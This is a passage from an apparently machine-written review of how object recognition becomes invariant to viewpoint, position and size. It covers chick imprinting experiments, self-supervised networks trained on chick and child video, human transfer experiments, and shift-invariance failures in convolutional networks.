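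Weak imprinting could explain these failures without any lack of invariance. Chicks imprinted less strongly on the drawings, and a chick that is less attached to its object will show a weaker preference for it from any angle. In a third experiment, Wood and Wood used flat red shapes, either filled in or drawn as outlines, and chicks imprinted about equally strongly on both. The chicks raised with outlines still showed no reliable preference for familiar shapes over new ones. This makes weak imprinting a less likely explanation, but the experiment tested only shape recognition, not tolerance to changes in viewpoint. Wood and Wood also acknowledge that a chick may tell two objects apart without preferring either.

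All the chicks had well over a hundred hours of early experience, but only some kinds of object led to good recognition, so the content of that experience clearly matters. It is less clear which part of the mechanism the unnatural objects disrupted. The shading on a real object moves as the object turns and gives information about its depth, so line drawings may contain too little information to learn from. Or chicks may need to see real surfaces before their neurons can detect edges and lines efficiently.

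### Is smooth motion required?

Studies of chicks make both a strong and a weak claim about smooth motion. Wood and Wood (2018) make the strong claim in their title, *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience With Temporally Smooth Objects*. The summary of *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition* makes the weaker claim that smoothness "facilitates" development and that its absence impairs it.

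The 2015 result fits the weaker claim better. The object in that study never moved smoothly, yet half of the chicks recognised it from new viewpoints. The chicks did worse than those in the 2013 study, but they also saw fewer pictures and a narrower range of angles. Wood and Wood say that the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of removing smooth motion. So smooth motion probably helps, but at least some chicks don't need it.

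The learning rules described earlier suggest why. When the view jumps by 15°, the change is no longer smooth, but the next picture still shows the same object. A neuron with a trace could link the two pictures, as long as the trace lasts across the jump. This fits Perry and colleagues' simulations, in which the trace rule worked better for widely spaced views than relying on overlap between them. The chicks' experience was therefore much less disruptive than that of the rats raised on scrambled films, in which consecutive frames could have quite different content. The chicks could also walk towards the screen, which made the image grow smoothly between jumps.

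### Networks in the same chambers

Wood's original conclusion depended on the assumption that a week with one object is too little for a general learner. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* by giving artificial networks the same kind of experience. They built a copy of the 2013 chamber in a video-game engine. A virtual agent walked to random places in it while looking at the object, then turned its head in each direction. Its camera supplied up to 80,000 small images for each rearing condition. The researchers roughly estimated that a newborn animal takes in that many in about four hours.

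The networks learned from these images without labels. The researchers then froze the networks' weights and trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of a network's outputs, to tell the chick's object from the unfamiliar one. The classifier learned from labelled images of both objects in 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and was tested on images from the remaining range, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

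Five learning algorithms, all using the same 18-layer convolutional network, scored between 68.5% and 82.6%. The best was SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for other images. Brains probably can't send error signals back through a whole network, but a further algorithm did well without doing so.

To separate the effects of architecture and learning, Pandey and colleagues varied the number of layers and tested networks with random weights. The table includes a small network that learned by a different method, linking successive images.

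| Convolutional network | Learning method | Untrained | Trained | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Linking successive images | 52.5% | 77.2% | 24.7 |
| 10 layers | SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% | 28.8 |
| 34 layers | SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% | 4.2 |

Before training, the 34-layer network was 16 points better than the 10-layer one. Each further convolutional layer combines its inputs over a wider area, so stacking more of them probably makes even random features more tolerant. But after training, the smaller network was almost nine points ahead. The benefits of architecture and learning did not simply add up, because each could largely replace the other. The smaller network learned from the images what the deeper one partly had from the start, and finished with a better solution for this chamber. Pandey and colleagues checked whether the deeper networks just needed more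 images, but smaller networks gained more from training at every dataset size they tried.

This pattern makes it difficult to tell how much of an invariance comes from wiring and how much from experience. The same score of about 77% could come almost entirely from architecture, as in the untrained 34-layer network, or from learning that began near chance, as in the 4-layer one. An animal's final performance would not distinguish these cases, but recordings or tests at hatching would, if the chick could be tested before it had learned anything.

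The number of layers is also an imperfect measure of built-in bias, because a deeper network has more spatial assumptions but also transforms the image more times and has more weights to adjust. Experiments that kept depth constant and removed only weight sharing, or only local connections, would show more precisely which assumption helps.

### Learning from time, and transformers

SimCLR usually gets help that chicks do not. The programmer chooses how to alter the copies of each image, such as by blurring them or changing their colours, and so chooses which changes the network learns to ignore. Pandey and colleagues therefore also trained networks without altered copies. These networks learned to give similar outputs to images within a window of three frames, about 300 milliseconds, and different outputs to images further apart. This is similar to the trace rule. The 4-layer network in the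 table learned this way, and its rise from near chance to 77.2% is the study's best evidence that experience of one object can create tolerance to viewpoint even in a network with few layers and no altered copies.

The researchers then replaced the convolutional network with vision transformers of four sizes. Untrained transformers of every size scored about the same, whereas untrained convolutional networks had improved with more layers. After training on successive images, the transformers matched or exceeded the chicks but did somewhat worse than convolutional networks trained the same way. Pandey and colleagues describe transformers as having no built-in spatial knowledge, which is too strong, since these share weights across patches, as did the ones trained on retinal waves. But they succeeded with much weaker spatial assumptions than a convolutional network has.

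Almost all the networks that learned from time also did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks. Their scores across the 12 viewpoint ranges correlated with the chicks' average about as well as an individual chick's scores did. This is some evidence of a shared strategy, but it comes from only 12 viewpoint ranges of two objects, and some views may be difficult for any system because they hide the parts that distinguish the objects.

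Pandey and colleagues withdraw Wood's earlier conclusion. They now argue that the newborn brain contains "generic temporal learning machinery" and that this is enough to learn invariant features from what the chicks saw. In this report's terms, their explanation has changed from inherited invariance to a learning rule with an inductive bias.

### What the networks' scores measure

The network results show that the chicks' surroundings contained enough information to learn from, which removes the main argument for inherited invariance in this case. The chicks may still not have learned in this way, because an inherited mechanism could produce the same behaviour.

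The comparison is also less equal than it appears from the matching chambers. A chick saw one object from one range of angles and then had to choose. The classifier saw labelled images of both objects from 11 ranges, so it had already learned what the object looked like from most sides. Even random features can do fairly well with that much training, so the untrained 34-layer network's score of 76.1% does not mean that an untrained chick brain of similar depth could recognise its object. When the researchers trained the classifier on a single range and tested it on the other 11, scores fell but stayed above chance.

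Pandey and colleagues also trained some networks on video from cameras worn by adults going about their day, then tested them on the chicks' objects. These networks did about as well overall as those trained in the virtual chamber, although some algorithms did better with one kind of training and some with the other. A network can therefore do well on this test without having seen the chick's object during training. It seems to learn general features that change in an orderly way as things turn, which the classifier then uses to learn the particular objects. This is encouraging for generalised invariance, but it means that the scores are little evidence of what a chick stores about its own object.

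The researchers also designed a test without labels, which is much closer to the chick's task. They attached a decoder to each trained network and taught the decoder to redraw images of the one familiar object from its familiar angles. If the network recognised the object from a new angle, the decoder should make smaller errors redrawing it than it makes on the unfamiliar object. This happened with the convolutional network and three of the four transformers, but the reported statistics imply a small difference, only about a fifth to a quarter of the typical variation between images.

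The virtual agent was also only a rough substitute for a chick. It could not see its own wings or feet, and it followed a fixed routine, whereas a chick chooses where to go and what to look at. The networks began with random weights, but a chick hatches after a period of spontaneous activity in its retina. The networks were also compared with chicks from only one experiment. In the line-drawing study, Wood and Wood proposed a stricter test, which is whether a model fails where chicks fail. A network that learned well from line drawings would be a poor model of a chick, however well it did with realistic objects.

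Most of this evidence, on both chicks and simulated chicks, comes from Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues. Automated tracking removes one source of bias, because no observer has to judge what a chick is doing, but other laboratories would need to repeat the main results. In related work, *Mom's shadow* (2009) reports that newly hatched chicks imprinted on a solid object could recognise it from its shadow, and could recognise familiar shapes in dot patterns that look solid only when they move. But those chicks had not grown up with so narrow a range of views.

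### Networks trained on what children see

Researchers can't raise a child with a single object, but they can record what children see and train networks on the recordings. In 2020, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* reported that networks trained on such video became invariant to some natural transformations. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, extended this with video from cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 31 months. They trained separate networks on each child's recordings, which totaled up to 194 hours per child.

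They tested the networks on nine tasks, such as naming objects and marking their outlines, each time using a simple readout trained on labelled examples. Scores were scaled so that a network trained on all of ImageNet gets 100%. On this scale, networks trained on a single child's video averaged 65% to 70%, and an untrained network of the same design averaged 18.6%. Convolutional networks and transformers of similar quality did about equally well. So for these tasks, experience made far more difference than the choice between the two architectures.

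Orhan and Lake use "strong inductive biases" to mean inherited assumptions about particular things, such as a built-in ability to pick out objects. Their results suggest that a learner may need fewer of these than some psychologists have supposed. But Orhan and Lake say that both architectures are still biased towards building complex features from simple ones and treating shifted images alike. The training also used random crops and colour changes, which teach tolerance to position, size and colour even if the video does not. The networks were worse than the ImageNet network at separating an object from its background, and Orhan and Lake leave open whether more video would close the gap or whether a stronger bias towards objects is necessary.

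Only one of the nine tasks focused on recognising particular objects as they moved and turned. Its readout learned 50 objects from labelled videos with six backgrounds and was tested on the same objects against five others. The training videos had already shown these objects moving, whereas a chick tested with new sides of its object had not seen those sides before.

Children also control what they see. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, recorded 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing with 24 toys, and tracked where they looked. They cropped a 14°-wide region around the centre of gaze and trained networks to give similar outputs to images close together in time. The networks identified the toys correctly 86.3% of the time, compared with 83.8% for crops from the middle of the camera's view and 73.6% for crops from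 random places. While holding a toy, toddlers looked at it for longer than adults did. Networks trained on the toddlers' video learned best when they linked images up to 1.5 seconds apart, whereas for adults' video, longer intervals only made the results worse. A slow learning rule suits toddlers because they keep one object in view while it turns. This study comes from a different laboratory than the chick studies and supports the same kind of learning, though it tested the networks on the same toys they had trained on.

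*A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025) examined images from 14 infants' mealtimes. For eight common categories, such as cups and chairs, an average of 48% of an infant's views of a category were of a single object. These views were often nearly identical but sometimes very different. In simulations, small training sets with a similar mixture helped networks recognise new members of a category. Seeing a few objects in many ways may therefore be better training than the small number of objects suggests. Pandey and colleagues offer the same explanation for chicks' success with only one object.

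Immature eyesight may also help. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) began training with blurred, nearly colourless images and gradually made them sharper and more colourful, linking neighbouring frames throughout. This led to better recognition than standard training, both on video of objects and on one child's recordings. An inherited timetable for eye development could therefore influence what the brain learns without specifying any of its connections.

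Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, changed the learning task instead. Their transformer receives one frame of a video and a tenth of the patches from another frame a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like and the later patches show how they have moved, so the network has to keep appearance and motion separate. To find an object, the researchers move one patch of it in the input and see which other parts the network predicts will move too, which requires no labelled readout. Trained on 868 hours of children's video, the network came close to systems trained with labels at tracking motion and marking out objects, and it identified which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well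 on most of the tasks.

Aw and colleagues distinguish between inheriting knowledge and inheriting a way of learning, and their results strengthen the case for the second. However, some knowledge came from the researchers, who designed the procedure that treats things moving together as one object. An infant would have to inherit or learn an equivalent. The tasks covered motion, depth and object boundaries, so they did not test whether the network would recognise an unfamiliar object from a side it had never seen.

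## Tests of human observers with unfamiliar objects

An adult can learn a new shape within minutes, so an experimenter can show it at one position, size or angle and soon afterwards test whether the person recognises it at another. If so, the person has shown a generalised invariance. As with adult animals, the test does not show where the invariance came from, because the person has watched other objects move for decades. People who gained their sight late could help to separate the effects of wiring from those of experience, but the best-known tests of such people measured other abilities, such as picking out by sight an object they had only felt.

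Testing whether people can recognize a shape regardless of its position requires a shape they haven't seen before. In 1991, Irving Biederman and Eric Cooper found that people named a drawing of a familiar object faster the second time they saw it, even if it had moved to another part of the visual field. But Bowers, Vankov and Ludwig (2015), in *The visual system supports online translation invariance for object identification*, point out that someone who has seen pianos in every part of the visual field can retrieve the word "piano" from any position, even if the brain stores a separate visual memory for each position.

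### Early failures to transfer across position

In 1990, Tatjana Nazir and Kevin O'Regan trained people to tell a complex pattern from several others shown at one place slightly away from the centre of gaze. Once people were 95% correct, the researchers tested them at that place, at the centre, and at the matching place on the other side. Accuracy fell significantly at both new places.

Marcus Dill and Manfred Fahle found a similar drop in performance in a task that required no training. They flashed two clouds of random dots one after the other and asked whether the clouds were the same. People answered faster and more accurately when both clouds appeared in the same place, and did worse the further apart the clouds were. In one experiment, a shift of 2° was enough to make matching harder.

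Dill and Fahle also found that people learn such patterns in two stages. After a few trials, people recognised them at well above chance, and they then improved slowly over as many as several hundred more. When the patterns appeared in a new position, accuracy fell back to roughly where the slow improvement had begun, which means that the quick learning had transferred but the slow improvement mostly had not.

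### Success with larger shifts

Bowers and colleagues taught people the names of six angular shapes, each 5° wide, that shared small features but differed in overall layout. People learned them on one side of the centre of gaze until they named 24 in a row correctly, which took about a hundred trials. An eye tracker covered the shape whenever a person looked towards it. When tested on the opposite side, people could still name most of the shapes. They did about as well when the shape stayed in the middle of the screen and the point they had to look at moved instead.

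*The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation* (Blything, Biscione and colleagues, 2020) reports a harder test with 70 people. It used 24 computer-drawn solid objects, grouped in pairs. The two objects in each pair had similar parts in different arrangements, and one belonged to category A and the other to category B, so people could not sort them by their parts alone. In most of the tests, each object appeared for only 100 milliseconds, too briefly for people to move their eyes to it.

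| Experiment | Shift | Time shown in test | Correct at learned position | Correct after shift | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues, shape moves | 11° | Extended | 92% | 71% | 16.7% |
| Bowers and colleagues, gaze moves | 13° | Extended | 91% | 77% | 16.7% |
| Blything and colleagues, learned at centre | 9° | Unlimited | 98% | 94% | 50% |
| Blything and colleagues, learned at centre | 9° | 100 ms | 97% | 82% | 50% |
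| Blything and colleagues, learned at one side | 18° | 100 ms | 97% | 89% | 50% |

Guessing inflates these scores, especially when there are only two answers. After correcting for it, most but not all of what people had learned still transferred. With two answers, people who recognise a fraction k of the objects and guess the rest score k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 89% then means they recognised about 78% of the objects, compared with 94% at the learned position. With six names, the same correction turns 77% into about 72%, compared with 89% at the learned position.

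Poor peripheral vision explains only part of the loss. When people had learned the objects both at the centre and 9° to the left, they scored 93% on the left and 85% at the equally blurred position on the right. The scores may overstate how well people in general perform, because Blything and colleagues excluded 17 other participants who could not finish the training in 90 minutes.

People might also have relied on verbal descriptions. O'Regan and Nazir reported that some of their participants thought of a dot pattern as a chessman or a bizarre telephone. Someone who does this can recognise the pattern at a new position in the visual field because chessmen are already familiar at every position. To check for this, Blything and colleagues asked 20 other people how much each object resembled something they knew. The average rating was 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, and in the experiments with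 18° shifts, accuracy was close to 90% even for the five objects with the lowest ratings. So verbal descriptions probably helped a little but do not explain the transfer.

### Why the results conflict

Bowers and colleagues suggested that the earlier studies had shown the patterns too briefly. Blything and colleagues' results with 100-millisecond flashes make that unlikely to be the main reason, although people lost less accuracy when they had unlimited time.

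Another possibility is that the early patterns were too alike. In *Translation invariance in object recognition, and its relation to other visual transformations*, Dill and Edelman (1997) tested this with six computer-drawn animals, flashed one after the other up to 8° apart. Blending each animal with the average of all six made them more alike and the task much harder, but changing their position still had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

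The effect of position depended on how the animals differed. Dill and Edelman separated the animals into floating heads, legs and tails. When two of these jumbles had different parts in the same arrangement, people compared them equally well across positions. When only the arrangement differed, moving the jumble reduced accuracy by a small but significant amount. Whole animals assembled from the parts of several species gave a similar result. This fits the other experiments fairly well, since the shapes in both Bowers's and Blything's studies differed mainly in arrangement, and moving them also reduced accuracy somewhat.

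Some of the early evidence may exaggerate how much moving an object impairs recognition. In Dill and Edelman's first experiment, people correctly said "same" 88.7% of the time when an animal reappeared in the same place and 82.4% when it had moved. But when the two animals were different, people did slightly worse if both appeared in the same place. The difference was therefore partly due to a bias towards answering "same" when the position was the same. Many earlier researchers had analysed only the trials with matching pairs, where this bias looks like a failure to recognise objects that have moved.

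The type of task also affects whether recognition depends on position, but not in a simple way. In *Effects of Spatial Separation in Visual Pattern Matching*, Larsen and Bundesen (1998) showed people two random patterns at once instead of one after the other, and the distance between the patterns did not affect how well people matched them. According to *Category learning induces position invariance of recognition*, learning to sort patterns into categories can produce memories that do not depend on position. But *Overcoming Location-Specific Category Learning* cites experiments in which people learned categories that required combining several features, and their learning remained specific to the location where it took place.

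The two stages that Dill and Fahle found offer the best explanation so far. If people quickly form a rough description that works anywhere and slowly add details tied to one place, tasks that depend on long practice with fine details should transfer worst. Cox and DiCarlo's monkeys had seen each of their very similar objects more than 20,000 times, and the learning in their neurons transferred only partly. *Position Specificity of Learning Using Complex Visual Stimuli* reports similar partial transfer in people who practised identifying faces and textures. When the images appeared in a new place, accuracy fell but stayed above its level before practice. The explanation remains provisional because nobody has yet varied practice, similarity and arrangement in one experiment.

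### One glimpse of a letter

In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) gave participants no practice with the objects. They showed a Korean letter for 33 milliseconds to people who did not know Korean. About two seconds later, they flashed either the same letter or a different one and asked whether the two matched. Each trial used a new pair of letters.

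Changing the letters' size hardly affected accuracy. When both letters appeared at the centre of gaze, people were correct more than 83% of the time even if the second was ten times as large as the first, or a tenth of its size. This was not significantly different from their accuracy when the size stayed the same. Dill and Edelman likewise found that performance did not drop when their animal figures doubled in size, and *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* cites evidence that practice at recognising objects transfers from one image size to another.

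Tolerance to position was more limited and depended on the size of the letter. After seeing a letter 2° high at the centre, people still recognised it well 7° away. With letters 0.5° high, accuracy dropped significantly after a shift of 1°. Three Korean readers easily recognised the letters at the same positions, so the small letters were legible there to people who knew them.

Non-Koreans did about equally badly when an unfamiliar letter appeared twice at the same peripheral place, which suggests that they had trouble seeing its details there. Their poor performance when the letter moved therefore does not quite show that recognition failed to transfer. The comparison between size and position is also not entirely fair, because moving a letter away from the centre of gaze takes it out of the area of sharpest vision, while enlarging it at the centre does not.

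People did worse when they first saw a letter in the periphery and then had to recognise it at the centre. Han and colleagues suggest that the first view left only a coarse memory, which lacked the details visible in the second. Performance dropped less when the letter reappeared on the opposite side, where vision is equally coarse. Blything and colleagues found no such disadvantage for objects first learned in the periphery, but their objects were much larger and people had many chances to study them.

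### Swapping objects during eye movements

In 2005, David Cox, Philip Meier, Nadja Oertelt and James DiCarlo swapped one object for another while people moved their eyes, a method DiCarlo's laboratory later used with monkeys. Afterwards, people tended to confuse the swapped objects when one appeared at the centre of gaze and the other away from it.

Bart and Hegdé count this experiment among the evidence that people learn invariance from temporal continuity. General fatigue or inattention cannot explain the confusions, because they involved the particular objects that the experimenters had paired. Like the experiments with adult monkeys, this one shows that experience can adjust an existing tolerance, but not that it can build one.

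### Rotation

Dill and Edelman used their six animals to compare rotation with changes of position and size. In one experiment, the second animal could appear 4° away from the first, turned in depth by 30° or 60°, or both. Turning it clearly made people slower and less accurate, but moving it did not. In another, the second animal could be turned, enlarged or shrunk, and again only turning it impaired performance. Since the people, animals and task were the same within each experiment, this is good evidence that human vision has more difficulty with rotation in depth than with a change of position or size.

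The result is unsurprising, since only turning an animal reveals surfaces that the first picture did not show. Dill and Edelman cite studies in which practice improved people's recognition of objects across viewpoints, but the improvement did not fully carry over to new objects.

Part of that practice may be linking successive views. In 2001, Guy Wallis and Heinrich Bülthoff showed people heads that turned while the face gradually changed into someone else's. People then tended to treat the different faces as views of one person. This did not happen when the views appeared in jumbled order, so both their timing and the smoothness of the change seem to matter.

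In the studies that Dill and Edelman review, rotating a picture in its plane had a strong effect, while changing its size had little or none. The effect of rotation is more surprising because one general mechanism could handle it for every object, as with a shift. Bowers and colleagues add that a rotated picture speeds up later recognition only if people had time to attend to it.

Bowers and colleagues took their shapes from Michael Tarr and Steven Pinker's research on this kind of rotation. In a 1989 study with similar shapes, Tarr and Pinker taught people to name each shape in a single orientation. At first, people took longer to name a shape the further it was turned from that orientation. After practice with several orientations, they named it almost equally fast in all of them. But at a new angle they slowed down again, in proportion to its distance from the nearest practised angle.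 They seem to have stored several views of each shape instead of learning to ignore rotation.

### How well pooling explains the pattern

Tolerance to position and size seems general, because it extends to shapes people have just seen for the first time, whereas much of the tolerance to rotation seems to come from learning each object or kind of object. Neurons in IT show a similar division. Zhang and colleagues describe neurons whose responses to faces and objects barely change with position or size, and only some of these neurons also tolerate a change of view.

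Pooling over position and size predicts several details of the human results. If neurons pool coarse features more widely than fine ones, people should tolerate longer shifts of large letters than of small ones, as Han and colleagues found. Pooling also discards some information about where each part was, so it should work better for telling a tiger's head from a mouse's than for noticing that the head and tail have changed places, as Dill and Edelman observed.

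An 18° shift is a more demanding test. Signals from each half of the visual field go to the opposite side of the brain, so an object learned 9° to the left and tested 9° to the right first reaches a different hemisphere. Pooling can explain the transfer only if neurons at some later stage combine signals from both hemispheres. Blything and colleagues cite recordings of IT neurons with receptive fields up to 26° wide, which would be wide enough to cover both positions. But those recordings used familiar stimuli, and the neurons might have acquired such wide fields by learning them.

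People tolerate rotation in the plane only weakly, so they do not have every invariance that pooling could provide. Evolution may have favoured pooling only across positions and sizes, because an object's orientation often carries useful information. Experience may have produced the same result, because eye movements and walking constantly change the position and size of an object's image, while people see most things upright.

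## Whether trained networks transfer invariances

Researchers can vary architecture and experience separately in artificial networks, which they cannot fully do in people or animals. They can train two architectures on the same images, or one architecture on two different sets of images. If a network then recognises an object in a position where that object never appeared during training, its architecture and training images were enough to produce the invariance, though a brain may acquire it in another way.

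In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained two very small networks to copy five-digit binary numbers. Each had five inputs connected directly to five outputs, but one used the same weights at every digit position. All the training numbers were even, so the last digit was always 0, and all the test numbers were odd. The network with shared weights copied every test number correctly, and the other copied 12% correctly. Training changes a connection in proportion to the activity of its input, so without sharing, a connection from an input that is always 0 keeps its random starting value. With sharing, the network learns what to do with a final 1 from the 1s in other positions.

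Networks that recognise photographs are more complicated, and some of their standard parts undo the benefit of sharing weights.

### How convolutional networks lose their symmetry

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested several widely used convolutional networks on 1,000 photographs. They shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and then moved it by one pixel, which people cannot notice. The shift changed some networks' answers almost 30% of the time.

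The main cause is subsampling. To save computation, most convolutional networks keep only some of the responses in a layer, such as every second one. If the image moves by one pixel, a feature may move from a position the network keeps to one it discards. By its last layers, one of the networks kept only every sixtieth position in each direction, so its responses were guaranteed to move with the image for only one in 3,600 (60 × 60) possible shifts.

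Engineers can blur the responses before subsampling, so that each feature leaves some trace at the positions the network keeps. Azulay and Weiss show why blurring is not a complete solution. In their example, a detector responds to a feature at one of seven positions in a row, and the next layer ignores any value of 5 or less.

| Stage | Feature at position 4 | Feature at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
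| Detector's response | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After blurring | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 |
| Values above 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 |

Blurring works as far as the third row, where both sets of values add up to 8. The threshold then removes everything on the left but leaves a 6 on the right, so pooling over positions no longer gives the same result for both. In tests with shrunken photographs, networks with added blurring still changed their answers about 15% of the time. A network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as an ordinary one, but it was practical only for small images.

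The final layers can break the symmetry too. Many older networks end with fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each feature at each position. If such a network learns to recognise a cup on the left, its weights for the same features on the right remain untrained. Averaging each feature over all positions before the final layer should solve this problem, as it did for Perin and Deny's digits. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, found that adding this step to the VGG16 network raised its accuracy at new positions to 98%. But ResNet-50, which already averages this way, failed at many positions in a checkerboard pattern that probably came from subsampling.

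Training did not restore shift invariance in Azulay and Weiss's networks, even though random cropping of the training photographs had shown them objects in slightly different places. Their answers were stable when a test photograph closely resembled the training photographs, as a centred close-up of a dog's face did. For photographs unlike any in training, a one-pixel shift changed the answer nearly 30% of the time. The networks seem to have learned to tolerate shifts in familiar kinds of image.

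### Learning to tolerate larger shifts

Biscione and Bowers tested much larger shifts. They trained networks on small images at the left edge of a large black canvas, then showed the same images all over the canvas. Only one of the five standard designs did well at most new positions without earlier training.

VGG16 recognised only 5% of handwritten letters at new positions, when guessing would give about 4%, but it recognised 84% if it had first learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet. The researchers suspected that the random cropping of those photographs had taught the network to tolerate shifts. To test this with simpler images, they trained VGG16 on letters scattered across the canvas and then on digits in one place only. It recognised the digits across the whole canvas 97% of the time.

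That is a generalised invariance, which the network learned from the movement of other objects. But letters and digits are made of similar strokes, so the network could have relied on parts it had already learned, as VisNet does. Transfer was worse when the second set of images was more complex than the first.

Part of that failure came from the second round of training. Biscione and Bowers measured how similar a network's internal responses to an image were when the image appeared in different places, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than responses to different images. Before any training, the score was nearly always below 0.2. After training on scattered images, it averaged 0.83 for kinds of images the network had not yet seen. It then fell as the network learned new images in one place. Because the network had partly lost the tolerance it acquired, a test only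 at the end would have underestimated what it had learned. The same could happen in animals trained for a long time with objects in one place, such as Cox and DiCarlo's monkeys.

Two further experiments examined what kind of experience the network needs. In one, the researchers divided the canvas into nine regions and showed two letters in each, so letters appeared everywhere but each letter stayed in its own region. The network did not learn to recognise these letters, or digits it was trained on later, in other regions. Apparently it has to be trained on the same thing in many places, as the trace rule and template theory also require.

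In the other experiment, some letters appeared everywhere while others appeared only in the top right quarter. The network did not fully extend its tolerance of shifts to the restricted letters, even though it learned both groups at the same time. This resembles Perin and Deny's example of a child who turns toys over but sees furniture from only a few sides. A possible reason for the incomplete transfer is that if a T appears only in the top right, a network can use its position to help identify it, and nothing in the training discourages this. A network that already tolerates shifts before it meets a new object has less opportunity to learn to rely on position.

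### Transfer from common objects to rare ones

Everyday experience also includes far more examples of some things than of others. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 49 kinds of handwritten Japanese character. The most common kind had 4,828 examples and the rarest had five. In one version of the experiment, the researchers rotated every training image by a random angle, so the network had thousands of examples from which to learn that the angle doesn't affect which character it is.

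They measured invariance by comparing the probabilities a network assigned to each kind of character before and after a further rotation. If these are pᵢ before and qᵢ after, the difference is

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero when rotation changes nothing. With only two possible answers, a change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40% gives D = 0.23.

The networks were much less invariant for rare characters than for common ones. This was also true when the researchers varied background brightness or stroke thickness, and when every character had the same number of original drawings and only the number of altered copies differed. The networks therefore needed training on many variations of each character, and variations of other characters were a poor substitute. Repeating the rare examples more often helped somewhat, but a repeated image does not show how the character looks at a new angle.

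Zhou and colleagues then trained a second network to produce realistic variations of any image it received, without giving it information about what the image showed. It could learn from common classes how lighting and backgrounds vary and apply these changes to rare ones. On photographs of German traffic signs, adding the artificial variations raised average accuracy per class from 64% to 75% with one training method, and from 77% to 81% with the best one. Accuracy did not improve on a much larger collection of plant and animal photographs. The researchers did not attempt rotation, because they knew of no network of this type that could learn it.

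The common classes therefore contained the information needed for transfer, but ordinary training did not use it well. The second network succeeded because its design separated how an image varies from what it shows. This supports the idea that an inductive bias can help a learner extend an invariance even when the bias does not specify that invariance.

### How much comes from the training data

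Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) found that training data mattered more than the choice between two architectures. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, they tested an 18-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, both before and after training on ImageNet. They scored invariance as (b − d)/b, where d is the distance between a network's responses to an image and its altered copy, and b is the distance between its responses to unrelated images. If b is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the score is 0.8.

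Training made both networks more tolerant of shifts and changes in colour or brightness. The transformer was more tolerant of shifts than the convolutional network before training, and slightly more tolerant after it. The untrained convolutional network was equivariant to shifts but not invariant, as expected from weight sharing alone.

By contrast, training made the networks less invariant to rotation. Photographs usually show things upright, so orientation helps to identify them. The result makes it more plausible that experience also explains people's weak tolerance to rotation in the picture plane.

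Both designs share weights across the image, so the study does not show that architecture is unimportant in general. It also measured tolerance on photographs from the same collection the networks had trained on. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) addresses new tasks more directly, using artificial images for which the researchers knew exactly which changes a network should ignore. Whether a network had learned the right invariances affected its performance on a new task far more than its architecture or the number of training examples did.

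### Correct answers without a stable invariance

A network can classify images correctly at every angle it was trained on without processing the angles alike internally. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small fully connected networks on digits in four orientations, leaving out the 9 because it looks like an upside-down 6. Some networks had tied weights, so that a quarter turn could not affect their output, while others had to learn from the rotated examples. The two kinds were almost equally accurate, at 94.6% and 94.0%.

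However, different orientations of a digit often produced very different activity inside the untied networks. Maps of which pixels most influenced each answer had a similarity of 0.17 across orientations, compared with 1 for the tied networks. The untied networks seem to have learned a separate set of features for each orientation.

The difference mattered when the researchers gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. The untied networks' learned invariance deteriorated rapidly even with a little blending, while the tied networks remained invariant. By the definitions used here, the untied networks' invariance was mostly stimulus-specific. These were small networks with five layers, so larger ones trained on richer images might learn a more general invariance. An ensemble can also be much more invariant than its members, as Gerken and Kessel found with a similar change from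 clothing to digits.

Moskalev and colleagues also penalized an untied network whenever it responded differently to a digit and its rotated copy. This made the invariance more general, and it largely held when the images changed from digits to clothing. But accuracy on rotated digits fell to 87.9%.

A network with two inputs and one output illustrates the likely reason. If an image is (1, 0), its rotated copy is (0, 1), and the weights are (0.8, 0.2), the responses are 0.8 and 0.2. The penalty moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), which makes both responses 0.5, but the strongest response the network can give to any input of length 1 falls from 0.82 to 0.71. The penalty by itself can only reduce a network's sensitivity. In the trained networks, it reduced sensitivity to changes in general, including some that probably helped tell digits apart. This is a milder form of the collapse that rules for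 learning from successive images must prevent.

### Learning the symmetry itself

Other methods give a network a way to represent the symmetry explicitly. Gregory Benton and colleagues introduced one such method, Augerino, in 2020. The designer supplies a family of transformations, such as rotations and shifts, and Augerino learns a range for each while it trains the network. For rotation, the range might start near zero and widen to 30° in either direction. To produce its answer, the network averages its outputs for copies of the image transformed within those ranges.

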